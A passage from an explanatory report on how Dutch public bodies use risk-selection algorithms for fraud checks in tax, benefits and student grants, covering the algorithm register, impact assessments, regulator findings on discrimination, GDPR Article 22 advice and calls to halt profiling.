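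That law matters because even a perfect register entry does not show a parent that an algorithm selected her file. In November 2025 Van Marum wrote that if risk selection leads to a check and then to a decision, the decision must mention the selection. Seven months later, Van der Burg reported that public bodies interviewed for a study were not yet doing this, although some were working on it.

### Indicators that fraudsters could exploit

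Public bodies may withhold an algorithm, or part of its description, if publication would help people evade checks. The launch letter allowed exceptions for criminal investigation, law enforcement, defence and intelligence. In the November 2025 letter (Ministerie van BZK, 2025), Van Marum added an exception for "gaming the system", where potential fraudsters could use information about a risk profile to adjust their behaviour. A body can then leave out the indicators open to manipulation, but it must be able to justify doing so.

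The case for secrecy is strongest when applicants control the information a model uses. Suppose a model adds points to claims for more than 200 hours of childcare a month. A fraudster who knows the cut-off can claim 199 hours, which defeats the check. Withholding the cut-off would prevent this, and the register entry could still disclose that the model uses the number of hours.

The same argument hardly applies to nationality or age, because applicants cannot change these to get a lower score. These indicators are also the most likely to raise questions of discrimination. An exception for manipulable indicators should therefore not have covered the nationality indicator in the old model. Officials may apply the exception too broadly, because they decide which of their own indicators it covers, and outsiders cannot contest an indicator they do not know about. Giving the full list of indicators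 to a regulator would reduce that risk without informing fraudsters.

The exception does not explain the Benefits office's missing entries. In June 2025 the office reported that none of its algorithms were exempt.

### Dutch and European impact assessments

The Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA) is a Dutch questionnaire for assessing how an algorithm may affect human rights. Researchers at Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry in 2021. A team with different expertise discusses why the organisation wants the algorithm, which data and design it will use, and what staff will do with the output. The team then identifies the fundamental rights at stake and considers whether any interference is necessary and proportionate. The IAMA therefore covers more than privacy, the main subject of a data protection impact assessment. It is part of the Algorithm Framework,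 but no statute requires public bodies to complete it.

The AI Act contains a binding equivalent, the fundamental rights impact assessment. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the Data Protection Authority expects it to become mandatory in December 2027. Public bodies, and companies that provide public services such as transport or care, will have to carry out an assessment before they use certain high-risk AI systems. So will users of systems that assess people's financial risk. They must examine the possible consequences for people, decide what to do about them and report to the regulator. The regulator has urged them to start practising and has opened a pilot in which participants try out the European reporting template.

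The European duty may have little effect on tax and benefits. In mid-2025 the Tax Administration, Customs and the Benefits office all reported that they had no high-risk systems. If those classifications stand, the algorithms they have registered as impactful will fall outside the duty, and the IAMA will remain optional for them. The old childcare model might have been a borderline case. The AI Act covers AI systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them, but the model only selected draft awards for a person to check.

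### Would they have exposed the childcare model?

The table shows what the algorithm register and an impact assessment would have disclosed about the 2013–2019 risk classification model if officials had filled in every field and assessed the model honestly before using it.

| Fact about the model | Register entry | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| It selected applications for a manual check | Yes | Yes |
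| Lacking Dutch nationality raised the score | Only if the data field was specific | Yes |
| How many points each indicator added | No | Possibly |
| Staff did not see why an application was selected | Probably not | Probably |
| Low-income and single parents were over-represented among the highest scores | No | Only through later measurement |
| The CAF anti-fraud team sometimes requested scores | No | Only if officials had planned this use |
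| A small error could cost a family a whole year's benefit | No | Only if the team looked beyond the model |

An accurate entry could still have misled readers. Officials might have listed nationality under "identifying data", the kind of heading the payroll tax entry uses. They could also have called the model "not self-learning", because its weights changed only when staff retrained it. In the field for human intervention, they would have written that an employee assessed every selected application, which was true and would have reassured most readers.

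In an impact assessment, officials would have faced better questions, but their answers might not have stopped the model from being used. The office's explanation of the nationality indicator had satisfied the deputy ombudsman in 2013, and the Data Protection Authority needed the scorecards to reach its stricter conclusion. The register entry would also have been written by the Tax Administration, which misled the Data Protection Authority.

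Some of the clearest discrimination would not have appeared in a register entry or an impact assessment. The 2014 request for data on Ghanaian applicants was a one-off query outside the risk model, so a description of the model would not have mentioned it.

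## What supervisors and auditors found afterwards

Agencies write the register entries and impact assessments for the algorithms they use. The Data Protection Authority and the Court of Audit, which audits central government, are mainly responsible for checking these accounts. These two bodies and other investigators have repeatedly found that agencies could not justify the criteria they used to select people, or had not examined whether those criteria discriminated.

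### A supervisor without new powers

The coalition parties promised an algorithm supervisor in their agreement of December 2021. In January 2023 the government set up a coordinating department inside the Data Protection Authority instead of creating a new agency. The department received €1 million for its first year, and its budget was due to reach €3.6 million in 2026. It looks for risks that affect several sectors, helps the many Dutch regulators that deal with algorithms work together, and explains the rules.

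The algorithm department gained no new powers to impose penalties. The Data Protection Authority still enforces the GDPR, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights monitors compliance with equal treatment law. The lack of new powers matters less than it might, because the GDPR applies to any algorithm that processes personal data, however simple. The Data Protection Authority imposed the fines of 2021 and 2022 before it had an algorithm department.

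In June 2026 the interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) told parliament that the government had designated both regulators, and several other bodies, as authorities for protecting fundamental rights under the AI Act. This lets them demand the documentation of high-risk systems, but the power will rarely help them oversee tax and benefits while the agencies responsible report that they have no such systems. The Dutch standards institute NEN is overseeing work on methods to test for bias in profiling algorithms that the Act does not cover.

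The Tax Administration is under the closest supervision, and the Data Protection Authority has monitored it under a special arrangement since 2024. In November 2026 the regulator concluded that the Tax Administration fell short in ten of the twelve areas examined, Dagblad010 reported. Some systems gave too many employees access to personal data, and the Tax Administration did too little to prevent discrimination in its selection criteria. The state secretary called the report sharp and clear in a letter presenting the findings to parliament, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). A spokesperson said it would take several more years to get data protection in order everywhere.

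### The Court of Audit's tests

In May 2022 the Court of Audit published a test of nine government algorithms. The auditors examined who was responsible for each one, the quality of its model and data, privacy, IT controls such as access rights, and ethical questions such as bias. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six had failings that could lead to bias, data leaks or unauthorised access. Nine algorithms are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole government, but the audit provided an outside inspection, which register entries do not.

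In 2025 the Court of Audit issued a warning about Persoonlijk begeleiden, the algorithm for finding parents who need a personal adviser. The warning concerned the advisers' notes of their conversations, which colleagues responsible for detecting abuse could read, according to Dagblad010. An audit of the model's accuracy alone would have missed this, because the danger came from what staff could do with the information. The Court of Audit reports to parliament and cannot order an agency to stop using an algorithm.

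### The student grant checks

DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. It gave each student who claimed this larger grant a risk score, to find those who were living at home. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* lists three of the factors that raised the score: being in vocational rather than university education, being younger, and being registered close to one's parents. A high score made a check and a home visit more likely. Between 2013 and 2022 DUO selected about 21,500 students this way.

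Journalists, not a supervisor, exposed the problem in June 2023, when the investigative platform Investico, the broadcaster NOS and a higher education news agency reported that nearly all the students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. This was weak evidence about the selection because it covered only students who had found a lawyer. Researchers later compared DUO's selections with group totals from Statistics Netherlands and confirmed that students with a non-European background were over-represented.

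In November 2024 the Data Protection Authority ruled that DUO had discriminated and violated the GDPR. Staff had based the risk factors on "experience and common sense", without objective justification. The education minister had already acknowledged the discrimination and apologised. The same month, the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

People had chosen the factors in DUO's model, which was not self-learning, and origin was not one of them. Dutch law calls this kind of effect indirect discrimination. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026) defines this as occurring when an apparently neutral criterion particularly disadvantages people with a protected characteristic, without an objective justification.

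Suppose two groups of different origin each contain 1,000 students, and 5% of each group cheat. A rule selects every vocational student who lives near their parents, which means 600 students in the first group and 200 in the second. If the selected students cheat at the same 5% rate, inspectors will catch 30 cheats in the first group and 10 in the second. They will also visit 570 honest students in the first group and 190 in the second.

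A ban on self-learning models or black boxes would therefore not have protected these students. The AI Act might not have protected them either, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Simple rules are easy for an outsider to examine, but someone has to do so, and DUO used its rules for about ten years.

### When selection counts as a decision

A second dispute is whether automated selection needs its own law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dutch law exempts public bodies from this ban, but not when the decision is based on profiling. If choosing a tax return for a check is such a decision, the Tax Administration needs specific legislation for it.

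In March 2024 the State Advocate thought that automated risk selection probably could fall under the ban in Article 22 (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*). The EU's Court of Justice had pointed the same way in December 2023, when it ruled that an automated credit score falls under Article 22 if banks almost always follow it.

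The finance ministry then asked the Data Protection Authority how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated selection tools, and the regulator replied in October 2024 with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*. The advice interprets "profiling" and "decision" broadly. Selecting claims above a certain amount is profiling if officials do it because larger claims often contain errors, but not if they do it because the law sets a different rate for those claims. A model that flags 1% of applicants as risky also profiles the other 99%.

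The regulator was stricter about which effects count. In normal cases, a routine check, a request for documents or a later tax assessment does not affect someone significantly enough to trigger the ban. Public bodies can therefore use automated risk selection without a specific law, but only under five conditions:

1. They examine the risk of discrimination in advance and deal with it.
2. They check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
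3. Selection has consequences for a person only after meaningful human intervention.
4. Selection has no other significant effects, for example because the system automatically shares the result with other agencies.
5. The person can find out about the selection, at the latest when the agency announces its decision.

The combined effect of selection can become significant if being selected one year leads to selection in later years, or if a rule makes certain groups much more likely to face corrections and investigations.

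The third condition is stricter than the regulator's position in 2020, when it accepted that staff could review the childcare model's selections without knowing the reason for them. The 2024 advice treats human intervention as meaningful only if the official knows how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision. The old childcare checks would probably fail this test. For a low-income family, months without the benefit could well be a significant effect. The advice also rules out selection criteria that nobody can properly examine, such as the weights in a neural network, because people could not challenge them effectively in court.

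In June 2026 the Ministry of the Interior (BZK) responded to a study by Drouen and colleagues of whether public bodies met the five conditions. The ministry wrote that an employee always handled the file before any decision with legal effects, and concluded that there was always meaningful human intervention. The evidence for this is weak, because Drouen and colleagues relied on group interviews with eleven bodies and a survey sent to 86, of which 42% answered most of the questions, and did not investigate how the selection tools worked in practice. Many of the bodies saw no connection between selecting a file and how staff then judged it. Five months later the Data Protection Authority concluded that the Tax Administration could not demonstrate meaningful intervention.

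The bodies in the study admitted shortcomings in how they dealt with discrimination. They had generally not explicitly considered the risk of it when developing and managing their tools. The researchers could not establish whether the tools were based on validated statistical research. The ministry acknowledged that testing for bias was not yet routine, and it will investigate whether a specific legal basis would protect people better.

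In August 2025 the regulator urgently asked the Tax Administration for a plan to test the selection tools, in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025). The Tax Administration delivered one in December. Under the plan, teams with legal, technical and ethical expertise will test every tool, starting with those that pose the greatest risks to citizens and small businesses. They aim to finish testing this first group by 31 December 2026 and repair any faults afterwards. In *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) the regulator called the plan a solid basis but warned that delays could lead to heavier enforcement.

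### Measuring bias without data on origin

Testing for discrimination by origin requires data that agencies are often not allowed to use. In the student example above, an agency without data on origin would see that its rule had selected 800 of 2,000 students, but not that 600 came from one group and 200 from the other. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, and the Tax Administration has paid a fine for keeping data on second nationalities that it did not need.

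In 2026 the Data Protection Authority temporarily allowed the Tax Administration to test its selection tools for bias using sensitive data it already holds lawfully, according to Monterie (2026), in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*. The use must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the Tax Administration must give people's fundamental rights extra protection. The permission covers only the current testing plan. The Tax Administration must meanwhile look for a permanent solution, possibly through experimental legislation.

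The regulator also said the Tax Administration may not correct bias by simply adding a protected characteristic to the model and letting it count in the selection. In the student example, if officials evened out the checks by subtracting points from everyone in the first group, two students with the same education and address would have different chances of a home visit because of their origin. Officials could instead remove or replace the factor that causes the difference, if they cannot justify it. The regulator warned that correcting bias can make a model less accurate and must not make its selections arbitrary.

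This answer does not help an agency that holds no data on origin. Such an agency could instead use the method in the DUO research, in which the statistics office links the records and returns only group totals. The agency can then learn how often it selects each group without storing anyone's origin.

On 7 December 2026 state secretary Eerenberg told parliament about a study of 1,400 Benefits office files. Van Arendonk (2026), in *Onderzoek*, reports that families with a Turkish or Moroccan background had faced additional checks more often, but that the study found no indications of discrimination. The exact cause of the difference is not fully known. This makes the study's conclusion hard to accept in full, because the Data Protection Authority treats any distinction an agency cannot justify as discriminatory, whatever its officials intended.

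### The call for a halt

In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an advisory body that the government created partly in response to the childcare scandal, recommended halting data-driven profiling in the enforcement of fraud and criminal law until safeguards were in place. According to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026), the commission argued that agencies were linking more and more data and that people often did not know they were being profiled, or by what criteria. It also said that after each scandal politicians discussed the incident rather than whether profiling was a suitable method. The commission accepted that a halt would seriously affect public agencies, but saw a greater risk in lasting social damage and high recovery costs.

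Public service providers want to keep using risk selection, with safeguards. Their network, the NPD, calls it essential in its *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026), but agrees that it requires care. For example, if 5% of applications contain an error, 1,000 random checks will find about 50. If a good selection tool raises the share to 15%, the same number of checks will find about 150. Finding that many at random would take 3,000 checks and bother 2,850 people who had made no mistake.

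This argument depends on the tool being better than chance and on the extra checks not falling unfairly on one group. The commission's chair, Joyce Sylvester, said the government must demonstrate both that profiling works and that it does no harm. The government cannot yet show this for many tools. The Data Protection Authority's first condition requires agencies to examine the risk of discrimination beforehand, but the regulator has accepted a plan under which the Tax Administration tests tools it is already using. A halt limited to untested tools would meet much of the commission's concern and leave agencies free to use tools that pass testing.

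The government has not adopted either kind of halt. In its June response, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (BZK) wrote that the cabinet took the commission's concerns extremely seriously and would send parliament a separate reply. In the same letter, the ministry described risk selection as valuable for fast and efficient public services and proposed to strengthen the safeguards in phases, because the agencies had said they needed time.
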